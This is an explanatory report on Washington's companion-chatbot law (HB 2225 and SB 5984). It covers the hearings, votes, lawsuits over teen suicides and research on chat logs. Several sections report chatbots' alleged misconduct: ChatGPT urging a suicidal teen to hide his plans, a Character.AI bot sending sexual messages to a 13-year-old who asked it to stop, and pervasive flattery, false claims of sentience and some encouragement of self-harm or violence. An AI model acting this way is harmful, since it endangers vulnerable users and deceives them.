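# Washington State's AI Companion Chatbot Bill (SB 5984) and the Law It Became

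## What SB 5984 proposed and how its House twin became law

SB 5984 was a bill in the Washington State Legislature to regulate AI companion chatbots, especially their interactions with users under 18. Governor Bob Ferguson requested it, and legislators held hearings on it in January and February 2026. The Senate passed it 38 to 11 on February 12, but the full House never voted on it. Both chambers instead passed HB 2225, an identical bill that had started in the House. Ferguson signed it on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Although SB 5984 died, nearly everything in the version the Senate passed is now law.

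A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. A companion chatbot does so in a way that can feel like a friendship or a romance. In an October 2025 slide presentation, *AI Companion Chatbots Under Review*, Washington's chief privacy officer, Katy Ruckle, described companion chatbots as systems that simulate human-like relationships through conversation, memory and personalization (Ruckle, 2025). Memory matters because a program that asks how yesterday's exam went is much easier to treat as a person than one that starts from nothing each time. Some companies sell products for this purpose, and the best known is Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. But a general assistant can fill the same role if a user confides in it every night. The governor's office had such assistants in mind too, and named ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot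 in its announcement of the bill.

To become law in Washington, a bill must pass the 98-member House and the 49-member Senate in the same words and then go to the governor. Sponsors often file the same text in both chambers so that committees on each side can start work immediately and the proposal has two chances to pass. Legislators call these "companion bills", but this report calls them "twins" to avoid confusion with companion chatbots. Each twin goes first to a policy committee, which holds a public hearing and may replace the bill with a rewritten version called a substitute. A Rules Committee then controls whether the bill reaches the floor, where members can offer amendments, including a "striker", which replaces the whole text. A bill amended on the floor is "engrossed". The law's full name is Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225 because a committee rewrote it and members then amended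 it on the floor. If the second chamber makes its own changes, the bill returns to the first chamber, which must agree to them. In 2026, the legislature had to finish all of this between January 12 and March 12.

### The bill as introduced

The original five-page text of the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2026), which Representative Lisa Callan filed on the last day of 2025, defined a companion chatbot as an AI system that simulated a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking personal or emotional questions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's private matters. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, the operator (the company or person offering the chatbot) had to disclose that the chatbot was not human at the start, every three hours and at each new session. For users it knew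 to be minors, the operator also had to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and avoid "manipulative engagement techniques", such as excessive praise meant to foster attachment or a show of loneliness when the user tried to leave. Operators could not offer a companion chatbot to anyone, adult or child, without a protocol for detecting suicidal or self-harming users and referring them to crisis services, and they had to publish that protocol along with a yearly count of referrals. A breach violated the state's Consumer Protection Act, under which the attorney general and private individuals can sue. The bill did not cover the general-purpose AI models underneath these products unless someone offered them as companions or they behaved like companions.

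Beau Perschbacher, Ferguson's senior policy adviser, told a committee that the governor's office had partly modeled the bill on a law California passed in 2025. The three-part definition comes almost word for word from a different California bill, AB 1064, which Ruckle had put on one of her slides three months before the session. Those slides listed only one pending Washington proposal on children's safety online, an attorney general's bill about social media and addictive feeds, so the chatbot bill was put together late and quickly.

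### Who asked for it, and why

Ferguson made the bill one of six "governor request" bills for 2026, alongside measures on vaccines, police impersonators and the rezoning of strip malls. The Washington Governor's Office, in *Governor Ferguson announces slate of 6 Governor Request Bills for 2026*, described it as partly a response to youth suicides connected to AI chatbots. At the first House hearing, Perschbacher said that Ferguson had read the press coverage of teenage suicides, and that when AI comes up the governor talks about his own kids and about parents trying to keep pace with the technology (Sanford, 2026, *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots*).

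Senator Lisa Wellman, a Democrat who had spent decades in the tech industry, including at Apple, sponsored the Senate bill. "I have not seen what I would call responsible oversight," she told Sanford, and she doubted that developers knew what their products could do. In an earlier interview for *Washington Gov. Bob Ferguson calls for regulations on AI chatbot companions* (Nickelsburg, 2026), Wellman called the suicides the visible part of the harm and said that other children had been left emotionally devastated. She also said Washington was coordinating its approach with California and Oregon because Congress had not acted.

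Callan, a Democrat from Issaquah, was the lead sponsor of the House twin. She said she wanted to keep the harms reported elsewhere from happening in Washington. The House bill had 31 sponsors, including Callan. The Senate bill had nine, and BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, lists eight as Democrats and one, Jeff Wilson, as a Republican.

### The hearings

The House Technology, Economic Development, and Veterans Committee took up HB 2225 at 8 a.m. on January 14, two days into the session, on an agenda with two other AI bills. Witnesses in Olympia sign in as for a bill, against it, or "other", and the "other" group on HB 2225 included people who wanted nearly opposite things.

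*Washington May Push AI Companies to Add Mental Health Safeguards*, a Seattle Times story reprinted by Government Technology, gives the best account of who said what in January. It describes a wide coalition of parents, mental health advocates, researchers, and former technology workers supporting the bills. Jackson Munko, a teenage student from Kirkland, told the House committee that he had watched people he loved struggle with suicidal feelings and feared a system that might reinforce such thoughts at any hour. Katie Davis, who co-directs the University of Washington's Center for Digital Youth, described a new set of manipulative designs that keep teenagers talking about highly personal topics. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, also spoke in support. According to another witness, Ruckle stressed that individuals' right to sue was vital to enforcement.

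Another witness, Jon Pincus, who runs a newsletter called The Nexus of Privacy, signed in as "other". His *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* responds to specific lines of the bill. Pincus wanted the bill passed but thought it too weak. He asked legislators to extend the ban on manipulative techniques to adults and to add a chatbot's use of "I" and "me" to the list of banned techniques. He also pointed out a loophole in the three-part definition that would let a developer escape the law by having the chatbot make leading statements rather than ask questions.

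At the same hearing, Amy Harris, who runs government affairs for the Washington Technology Industry Association, opposed the bill. She argued that it would make companies liable for human behavior they could not control or predict, and that legislators were working from "rare, horrific outliers" while regulating a much larger set of AI tools. The committee's chair, Representative Cindy Ryu, objected and asked whether Harris thought losing a child was an outlier. Harris said of course not, but repeated that such cases were very rare, and Ryu answered that the children do not come back to life.

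Six days later, on January 20, the Senate Environment, Energy and Technology Committee heard SB 5984. Wellman opened by arguing that the companies had built the playground and were responsible for the safety of the children in it. *Washington Legislature Grapples with Slew of Bills Regulating AI* (Sundberg, 2026) reported that Laura Marquez Garrett, an attorney who represents families in suits against technology companies, called the injuries "design-based harms", arguing that some AI products produce sexual abuse or encouragement of suicide and others do not. Kelly Stonelake, who said she used to work at Meta, told senators that the company would do whatever it took to increase engagement. Nick Fielden, an analyst with the attorney general's office, defended private lawsuits, which had become the opposition's main target. Some witnesses wanted only the attorney general to have enforcement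 power.

Pincus made the same requests again and complained that the bill had no privacy protections. In *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony*, he also disagreed with another speaker, who had suggested moving the protections for adults into a separate bill because of President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Pincus replied that the bill already covered adults in several places, and that most experts thought the order had no legal force over the states.

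The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, also took the position of "other" in a letter. CCIA (2026) agreed that children deserve more safety online but objected to most of the operative text. It asked whether customer service bots, productivity tools or wellness apps might count as companions. It called the standards for manipulative behavior too vague to follow, predicted that some companies would shut minors out, and warned that the legal risk would affect smaller firms most. That last claim deserves some caution because it comes from an association of mostly large companies.

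The House committee held a third hearing on February 20, this time on SB 5984, which had already passed the Senate. Most of the criticism came from people who wanted a tougher bill. Pincus reported in *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)* that the first witness, William Agnew, a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for protecting users of every age from manipulative techniques, and that Jared Moore of Stanford and Eric Lin, an independent researcher, discussed the subject in more detail. Because his main point had already been made, Pincus spoke about privacy instead. He proposed that the state treat everything a user tells a companion chatbot as consumer health data under My Health My Data, Washington's existing law on such information.

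Citizen Portal's *Washington committee hears experts and students on bill* (2026) covers more responses to the bill, but an AI model wrote the summary and it carries a warning about errors, so its details are less reliable than those from the other sources. It reports that the Washington State PTA and several high school students supported the bill but asked for room for narrow classroom tools, and that TechNet, an industry group, declined to oppose the bill but raised concerns about private lawsuits. If that is right, part of the industry had softened its position since January.

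Outside the hearing, Tee Sannon, who directs technology policy at the ACLU of Washington, told Sundberg that the bill was the wrong approach, and preferred either protections built into devices or rules that cover everyone. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), asked both chambers to drop judgments about tone, such as what counts as "excessive praise", and to add a legal defense for operators who make the disclosures and maintain a crisis protocol in good faith. Character.AI said it was reviewing the bill and welcomed working with lawmakers. OpenAI and Google did not answer Nickelsburg's requests for comment.

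### From two bills to one law

On January 23 the House committee chose Representative Thomas's rewrite of HB 2225 over one from Representative Barnard, the committee's ranking minority member. Thomas's version added hourly reminders for minors and a ban on mimicking romance with them. The committee also rejected Barnard's proposal to remove private lawsuits from the bill. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances AI "companion chatbot" substitute after rejecting private-rights amendment* (2026), again written by an AI model, reports that the committee voted seven to three to advance the bill, with three members excused. The bill's published history records only that a majority favored it.

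The Senate committee approved a very similar substitute for SB 5984 on January 30. Both January versions contained two provisions that were later dropped: a notice to users seeking medical advice that the chatbot is not a health care professional, and a long definition of what it means for an operator to "know" a user's age.

On February 12 the Senate adopted a striker from Wellman that replaced the whole text of SB 5984, then passed the bill 38 to 11. That was the bill's only floor vote in either chamber, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy in *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026). On February 17 the House adopted a striker from Callan to HB 2225, accepted one of Barnard's three amendments, rejected another (Barnard withdrew the third), and passed the bill 69 to 28. Pincus noted that February 17 was the last day before a legislative cutoff.

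By this point the two bills were nearly identical again. They had the same wording for the eight banned techniques and the same new definition of a companion chatbot. The Senate version still exempted underlying general-purpose models, while the House version instead exempted educational uses and educational institutions. Most of the remaining differences were minor differences in wording.

For about two weeks, both bills kept moving, each in the other's chamber. On the morning of February 20, the House committee heard testimony on SB 5984 while the Senate committee voted on HB 2225 without having held a hearing on it. Pincus guessed, plausibly, that leaders wanted to be able to use whichever chamber had floor time to spare. The House committee approved SB 5984 with amendments on February 24. The bill went to the House Rules Committee the next day and stayed there.

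HB 2225 reached the Senate floor on March 6. Senators adopted one more Wellman amendment and rejected one from Senator Boehnke, the ranking minority member on the committee. The Senate made small changes, replacing the House's broad exclusion for education with a narrower one for curriculum-aligned teaching tools and slightly widening the exclusion for video game bots. The bill passed 43 to 5, with Boehnke voting yes. FastDemocracy's page on the House bill does not list Jeff Wilson, the Senate bill's only Republican sponsor, among the yes votes.

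Because the Senate had changed the text, the House had to vote again. It accepted the changes on March 11 and passed the final version 74 to 21. The yes side had gained seven members and lost two since the February vote. Barnard, who had tried to rewrite the bill and to remove its provision for private lawsuits, voted for it both times.

The House bill went to Ferguson on March 12, the last day of the session. Legilist's *SB 5984* (2026) shows that a resolution returned SB 5984 to the Senate Rules Committee the same day, as usually happens to bills the other chamber hasn't finished. The House bill already contained its provisions. Ferguson had 20 days to decide on the House bill, according to the lawyers Pinto and Nalaschi's *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action* (2026). He signed it on March 24, 12 days after receiving it, according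 to the law firm Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

### What changed along the way

The table compares the introduced bill with the final text in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). The starting date of January 1, 2027 and enforcement through the Consumer Protection Act did not change.

| Subject | Introduced bill | Law |
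|---|---|---|
| What counts as a companion chatbot | Remembers past sessions, asks unprompted personal or emotional questions, and sustains a personal dialogue | Gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions |
| Underlying general-purpose models | Exempt unless offered as, or behaving as, a companion | No separate exemption |
| Educational tools | No exclusion | Excludes narrowly tailored, curriculum-aligned tools without open-ended companionship |
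| "Not human" notice, all users | Only if a reasonable person would be misled; at the start, every three hours and at each new session | Always; at the start and every three hours |
| Chatbot claiming to be human | No rule | Operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| When the rules for minors apply | Operator knows the user is a minor | Operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors |
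| Repeat notices for minors | Every three hours and at each new session | Every hour |
| Manipulative engagement techniques with minors | Prohibited; three examples | Reasonable measures to prohibit them; eight examples |
| Self-harm content | Prevent content encouraging or describing self-harm | Reasonable measures to prevent content encouraging self-harm or describing how to commit it |
| Where the self-harm protocol appears | Operator's website | Website and any app that offers the chatbot |

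### The session's other AI bills

The chatbot bill was one of at least 14 AI bills that Sundberg counted in late January, and it did better than most. HB 2157 would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems and required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. It was on the committee's January 14 agenda with HB 2225, but the committee took no action on HB 2157 when it met to vote on January 23. By early March, the bill had failed, as had limits on algorithmic price setting and a bill on the transparency of AI training data, according to Sanford (2026) in *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots*. A broader consumer protection bill, SB 6284, also died in committee. HB 2515, on the power use and electricity costs of data centers, got further but stalled in the Senate Ways and Means Committee. Its sponsor, Representative Beth Doglio, told KNKX (2026),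 a public radio station, that she would bring it back the following year.

A few other bills fared better. Ferguson signed an update to the state's right-of-publicity law, which gives people recourse when someone uses an AI-generated copy of their voice or image without permission. HB 1170, which would make AI developers label generated images, audio and video, passed the House 56 to 37 on February 13 and had cleared two Senate committees by March 2, though Harris had called it "unworkable" at its Senate hearing. SB 5956, against AI-driven surveillance and discipline in schools, was also still under consideration in early March. The trade groups were opposing several bills at once. Aodhan Downey, who wrote CCIA's letter on the chatbot bill, told Sanford that developers worried state laws would differ just enough that obeying one could mean breaking another.

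## What is known about harm to young people from companion chatbots

When the governor's office drafted the bill in late 2025, the case for it rested mostly on a few deaths that families had described in lawsuits and to reporters. Ruckle's slides from that October give a fair idea of the evidence state officials had. Ruckle counted three lawsuits by parents whose children, aged 13, 14 and 16, had died by suicide after using companion chatbots, and quoted parents who had testified before the US Senate in September. Citing a law firm's blog, Ruckle also warned of mental health risks, including addiction, one-sided attachments and "AI psychosis", a popular label for delusions that a chatbot triggers or feeds.

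The slides also mention safety tests by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology. In those tests, chatbots encouraged suicidal behavior and promoted eating disorders in conversations with accounts set up to look like teenagers'. Such tests show how chatbots can respond, but not how often real teenagers get these answers or what happens to them afterward. On those questions, lawmakers had mainly the individual cases.

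### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after an extended relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes her central claim that he died as a result of extensive and deeply intimate conversations with chatbots on the platform. The founders had returned to Google weeks before the lawsuit as part of a deal that brought Character.AI $2.7 billion.

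According to the legal filings Sanford described, the boy had an intense emotional attachment to the chatbot, which wrote "please come home to me as soon as possible" shortly before he died. His parents also allege that the chatbot exploited and sexually groomed him, according to an NPR investigation republished by OPB as *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

The quoted message doesn't mention death. How much it mattered depends on everything the boy and the chatbot had written before it, and on the rest of his life. In 2025 a federal judge rejected the company's free speech defense and let the product liability claims go ahead, without deciding whether they were true. In January 2026, the month of the first hearings in Olympia, Character.AI settled with Setzer's family and other families who had sued, so no jury considered the evidence.

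One of those families lost Juliana Montoya, a Colorado girl who began talking to Character.AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023. Part of the evidence in her case is unusually direct, because police recovered chat logs from her phone. OPB reports that the logs show the chatbots introducing sexual content she had not asked for. Her early replies included "I'd like it if you stopped." She later confided in a different chatbot about severe mental health problems, which her mother believes came largely from shame over the earlier conversations.

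That last step is a grieving parent's interpretation, and nobody can check it now. But the case for protecting children from such messages doesn't depend on that interpretation. It is wrong for a product to keep sending sexual messages to a 13-year-old who has asked it to stop, whatever happened later.

In Character.AI's public response to the Washington bill, its head of safety engineering, Deniz Demir, told Sanford that users' safety was the company's highest priority and that it had recently stopped Americans under 18 from having open-ended chats on the platform. The response avoided the facts of these cases. The company made the change after the deaths, and it removed the feature at the center of the complaints for minors, the bill's main focus.

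The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million. In the announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The bankruptcy court will hold a hearing on the sale on December 7 and 8. If the judge approves, the company expects to close the sale around December 31, the day before Washington's law takes effect.

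### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to end his life (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). In the complaint, the family blames "deliberate design choices" that OpenAI made when it released GPT-4o, the model Raine used, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. The case matters to the Washington bill for a different reason from Setzer's, because Raine was using a general assistant rather than the invented characters that Character.AI sold.

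Ruckle quoted Senate testimony that ChatGPT had gone from being Adam's homework helper to his confidant and then his "suicide coach". By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. When Adam wrote that he wanted someone at home to notice what he was planning and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden and offered the chat as "the first place where someone actually sees you."

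OpenAI responded in court that November, calling the death a tragedy but saying that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes a passage in which OpenAI also attributed the death at least partly to his "misuse" of the product.

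The misuse argument is a weak explanation of what happened, since a suicidal teenager is the sort of user who won't follow the terms of service. The argument about his earlier history is more serious, because if he was already at high risk, the family has to show that ChatGPT made things worse. They can't establish from chat logs alone what he would have done without it.

The two sides' counts could both be right. If so, ChatGPT brought up suicide roughly a dozen times for every time it directed him to help, though some of those mentions were presumably part of the referrals. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then continue the conversation that prompted the recommendation. After the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025, sued over his relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot, Google also replied that Gemini had referred him to a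 crisis hotline.

The Raines' suit against OpenAI was still pending as of September 2026. Early that year, a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to group 12 suits against the company and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) identifies two cases in the group that involve minors, Raine's and that of a 17-year-old named Lacey. The San Francisco court will handle the cases together because they raise common questions of law and fact, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs.

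In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced new cases against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued the company the same week, and Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cite the flattery and imitation of human emotion in some of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company was trying to build dependency. All of these are still allegations, and the eight state complaints share long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight separate investigations.

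### How many teenagers use chatbots this way

Common Sense Media found that about one in three teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, a figure that came up around the January hearings. Sanford reported that this category includes emotional support, friendship and conversation practice as well as romantic role-play. The figure therefore combines teenagers who rehearse asking someone to a dance with those who talk to a chatbot instead of friends.

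Figures from other surveys range from 13% to about 75%, mostly because the surveys count different things. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these figures. Ruckle's slides include another, from the material for a proposed federal law on chatbot education.

| What the survey counted | Share | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
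| Teens who use AI companions | About three in four | Ruckle |
| Teens who regularly use AI for companionship | 52% | Moore and colleagues |
| Teens who had an AI companion in the past year, or know someone who did | 42% | Moore and colleagues |
| Teens who have used AI companions for social interaction and relationships | About one in three | Sanford |
| Teens who use generative AI for emotional support | 13% | Moore and colleagues |
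| US adults who have used AI for social companionship | 16% | Moore and colleagues |

The 42% figure is the least useful for estimating how many teenagers have a companion, because everyone who knows about one student's chatbot can answer yes. The 13% figure, which still represents a lot of teenagers, comes closest to the situation in the lawsuits, where a teenager in distress turned to a chatbot for support. In the polling on Ruckle's slide, only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI companions, which fits with families discovering the conversations only after a death.

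These numbers show that use is common, but they don't measure harm. Both sides of the argument can cite them. If the products are dangerous, many children are exposed to them. Setzer and Raine died by suicide, but with use this common, most teenagers who confide in a chatbot clearly do not.

### What research says about cause

A survey taken at one moment can show whether people who use companion chatbots more are also lonelier or more distressed, but it can't show why. Chatbots might make people lonelier by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends, or lonely people might turn to chatbots for company. Parents' conflict, bullying or depression could also lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. A long-term study that follows the same teenagers can only partly separate these explanations. The cleanest test is a randomized trial, where chance decides who gets the chatbot.

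At least one such trial found a benefit. Moore and colleagues describe a trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues in which US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used an AI therapy chatbot, and their symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. Because participants were assigned at random, the difference is good evidence that the chatbot had an effect. But the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a therapist, so it doesn't show that the two were equally good. And because it tested a chatbot built for treatment, and tested it on adults, it provides little evidence about how a romantic chatbot character affects a 14-year-old.

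In another study that Moore and colleagues summarize, participants struggled to tell chatbots' answers from therapists' and rated the chatbots' answers as more empathetic. That could make a chatbot good company for someone with nobody else to talk to, but it could equally make a bad chatbot persuasive.

The same review's evidence of harm comes from weaker study designs. One group found 38 patients in psychiatrists' case notes who indicated that a chatbot might have played a harmful role in their mental health. These notes are useful because clinicians wrote them without a lawsuit in mind, but a person who is becoming ill may also start using a chatbot more. Another group used a user survey and expert workshops to identify 21 kinds of psychological harm, including over-reliance, emotional attachment and social withdrawal, but did not estimate how often they occur. Moore and colleagues also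 cite a simulation in which flattery from a chatbot could lead to delusional beliefs. This makes the effect plausible but doesn't show that it happens in real people. Research on how companion apps respond when users try to say goodbye is closer to the behavior Washington's law targets.

### The chat logs

The research most closely tied to the bill is Moore and colleagues' study. Three of its authors, William Agnew, Jared Moore and Eric Lin, testified before the House committee on February 20. In an account of the hearing, Pincus doesn't name the study they drew on, but this one came out the following month and deals with the same subject.

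The researchers obtained chat logs from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Some answered a survey that the team advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people who report emotional harm from AI. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. That was too many to read closely, so the team defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had one of Google's Gemini models label every message. The team checked 560 of the labels by hand, and the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

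Two researchers checked the most sensitive categories more strictly, reading every message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They rejected 12 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 51 of the 133 flagged as violent. This makes the remaining cases reliable, but it can't recover any that the model missed.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages in these conversations were sycophantic, meaning they affirmed or flattered the user or the user's ideas. The chatbots attached some grand significance to what the user was saying or doing in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as a sentient being, and one of them died by suicide while messaging with it.

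Romance seemed to create a feedback loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it back within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. When the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

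The chatbots responded inconsistently to the 69 suicidal messages the researchers confirmed. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. When users expressed violent thoughts toward others, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the share of sycophantic messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another, and the share of encouraged violence as both 33% and 17%. It also reports romantic interest from all 19 users in its results but from 15 of them in its recommendations. These discrepancies are probably errors or differences in what the team counted, and they don't change the general picture, but the exact percentages aren't reliable enough to support a policy argument.

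The bigger problem is that all 19 people, or their families, already believed a chatbot had done harm when they joined the study, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study has no comparison group of ordinary users, and chatbots may flatter them just as often. If so, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 got into trouble. The link between declarations of love and longer conversations is also hard to interpret. A chatbot's declaration of love may keep someone talking, but someone who is infatuated will also talk for longer and draw out more declarations. The researchers acknowledge that their results are correlations and call for studies that can establish cause.

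The study is also limited as evidence about children, because only four of the 19 people gave their ages, and those four were between 30 and 55. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. The study therefore better supports the ban Agnew and Pincus asked the House committee for, which would protect users of every age from manipulative techniques, than the one the legislature passed, which protects only minors. Ruckle argues in the slides that teenagers are easier to manipulate than adults, which is a reasonable guess, but these logs can't show whether it's true.

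### Are the cases "rare, horrific outliers"?

Amy Harris, the technology industry lobbyist, used that phrase in January to argue against the House bill. She claimed that such cases are rare and that suicide has "deeply complex human" causes that the bill ignored.

NPR's review of legal records, published in September 2026, found at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that state attorneys general, in the fight over Character.AI's bankruptcy, said the company's data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Dividing the number of lawsuits by the number of accounts would not show that the risk of harm is tiny.

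The result would mean very little, because the lawsuits cover several companies and include adults, while the accounts belong to one company, and one child can have several accounts or lie about their age. More importantly, a lawsuit happens only when a family finds the conversations, connects them to the harm and gets a lawyer. Montoya's family learned what was in her chats because police examined her phone. A teenager who becomes withdrawn, or who gets sexual messages and tells nobody, won't appear in a count of lawsuits. Harris was right that the known deaths are few compared with the number of users, but nobody has shown that harm in general is rare.

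The deaths also prove less than the bill's supporters sometimes suggest. In any group of two million teenagers, some will die by suicide in a given year whatever apps they use, and many of them will have used a popular chatbot. Such cases alone therefore can't show that chatbots raise the suicide rate. Showing that would require comparing teenagers who use chatbots with similar teenagers who don't, and a count of lawsuits doesn't provide that comparison.

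Harris's second claim is true, and OpenAI's account of Raine's history is an example of it. But it's a better defense against a damages claim than against safety rules. Safety rules are supposed to protect people like a teenager with years of suicidal thoughts, so what matters is how the chatbot responds when that teenager talks to it. And if the plaintiffs' attorney Laura Marquez Garrett was right that only some AI products encourage suicide, users' troubles can't be the whole explanation. However, the testimony Sundberg quoted includes no rates for different products.

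This uncertainty weakens the case for some rules more than others. To justify a rule against chatbots encouraging children to self-harm, it is enough to show that they sometimes do, and there is sufficient evidence of that. A broad restriction based on the claim that ordinary companion chatbot use makes teenagers lonelier or more depressed would need much better data.

The companies hold much of the information that researchers lack. Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymized reports of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases where a user's behavior looked worrying but nobody reported an injury. Those records could show how often dangerous conversations happen and which ones get worse. Researchers would still have to follow teenagers outside the chat to learn whether the chatbot affected their lives.

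## Which chatbots and companies the law covers

A law prompted by deaths like Sewell Setzer's and Adam Raine's needs a definition that covers both character apps and general assistants but leaves out many other chatbots, such as those that track parcels for customers. Washington's legislators went through two definitions in about six weeks and kept the much wider one. It covers general assistants with memory fairly clearly, but its limits are less clear, mostly because legislators didn't define two important words, "relationship" and "emotional".

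### From three behaviors to one ability

The Washington State Legislature's introduced text defined a companion chatbot by three behaviors: memory, unprompted personal questions and a continuing personal dialogue. The "and" before the last one implied that a chatbot had to show all three. The Legislature's January rewrites, *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and its Senate counterpart, *Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026), made this explicit by requiring "all of the following actions".

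A developer could therefore escape coverage by dropping any one of the three behaviors. Jon Pincus had pointed out a loophole in the rule about questions. A chatbot could write "You seem lonely tonight" instead of "Are you lonely tonight?" and get the same reply. In his Senate testimony, Pincus also imagined a chatbot saying that it had a question but wasn't sure the user wanted to hear it. Most people would tell it to go ahead, and the question would then arguably be a direct response to the user, which the definition didn't count.

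Pincus proposed either rewording the item to cover more than questions or deleting it. The House committee did neither in January, although Pincus had written to its members the day before the vote that every AI expert he'd talked to expected unscrupulous operators to use the gap.

In February both chambers dropped the whole list. Under the law, a companion chatbot is an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", for instance by showing human-seeming traits, and is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The definition no longer depends on how the chatbot phrases its emotional remarks. Pincus later agreed in The Nexus of Privacy's *2026 Washington state legislature* (2026) that legislators had dealt with the loophole, though not in the way he had suggested.

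The words "able to" widen the coverage most. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, distinguishes definitions based on what a chatbot does from those based on what it can do. The introduced bill used the first approach and the law uses the second, so a chatbot that could sustain a relationship now counts even if most people only ask it for recipes. Gluck (2026) warns in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that this approach may bring in tutors and assistants whose main function isn't companionship. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, describes the law as dealing with chatbots that "act like friends or companions", which describes legislators' concern well but is narrower than the law itself.

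Most of the definition's other elements exclude very little. The law defines AI as technology that uses data to train statistical models, so it doesn't cover a bot that only picks from prewritten answers according to a fixed script. But almost any product built on a modern language model takes ordinary language and gives adaptive, human-like answers, so whether the law covers it depends mainly on whether it can sustain a relationship.

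The lawyers Pinto and Nalaschi think this could describe many common chatbots, as long as they recognize users between sessions. A company could reply that remembering a detail such as someone's shoe size is only record-keeping and doesn't amount to a relationship. That argument is sensible, but it gets weaker as the memories get more personal. A chatbot that remembers the anniversary of a user's mother's death and brings it up kindly is doing what a friend does. The law doesn't specify when remembering things about a user amounts to a relationship.

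The word "interactions" may also narrow the law's coverage. Elsewhere, the law requires a notice at the beginning of an interaction and more notices every few hours while it continues, so an interaction seems to be a whole session rather than a single message. If so, a chatbot that forgets everything when the session ends may not be a companion chatbot. A company could then argue that it had no duties under this law even if a suicidal teenager spent a whole night talking to its chatbot. A court might reject that argument if users could reopen and continue an old conversation, or if the same character greeted them every time. Still, memory will probably be the most practical test of coverage, even though the new definition no longer mentions it.

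### The four exemptions

The law exempts four kinds of product, each only if it meets a condition. A product that fails its condition counts as a companion chatbot only if it also meets the law's definition of one.
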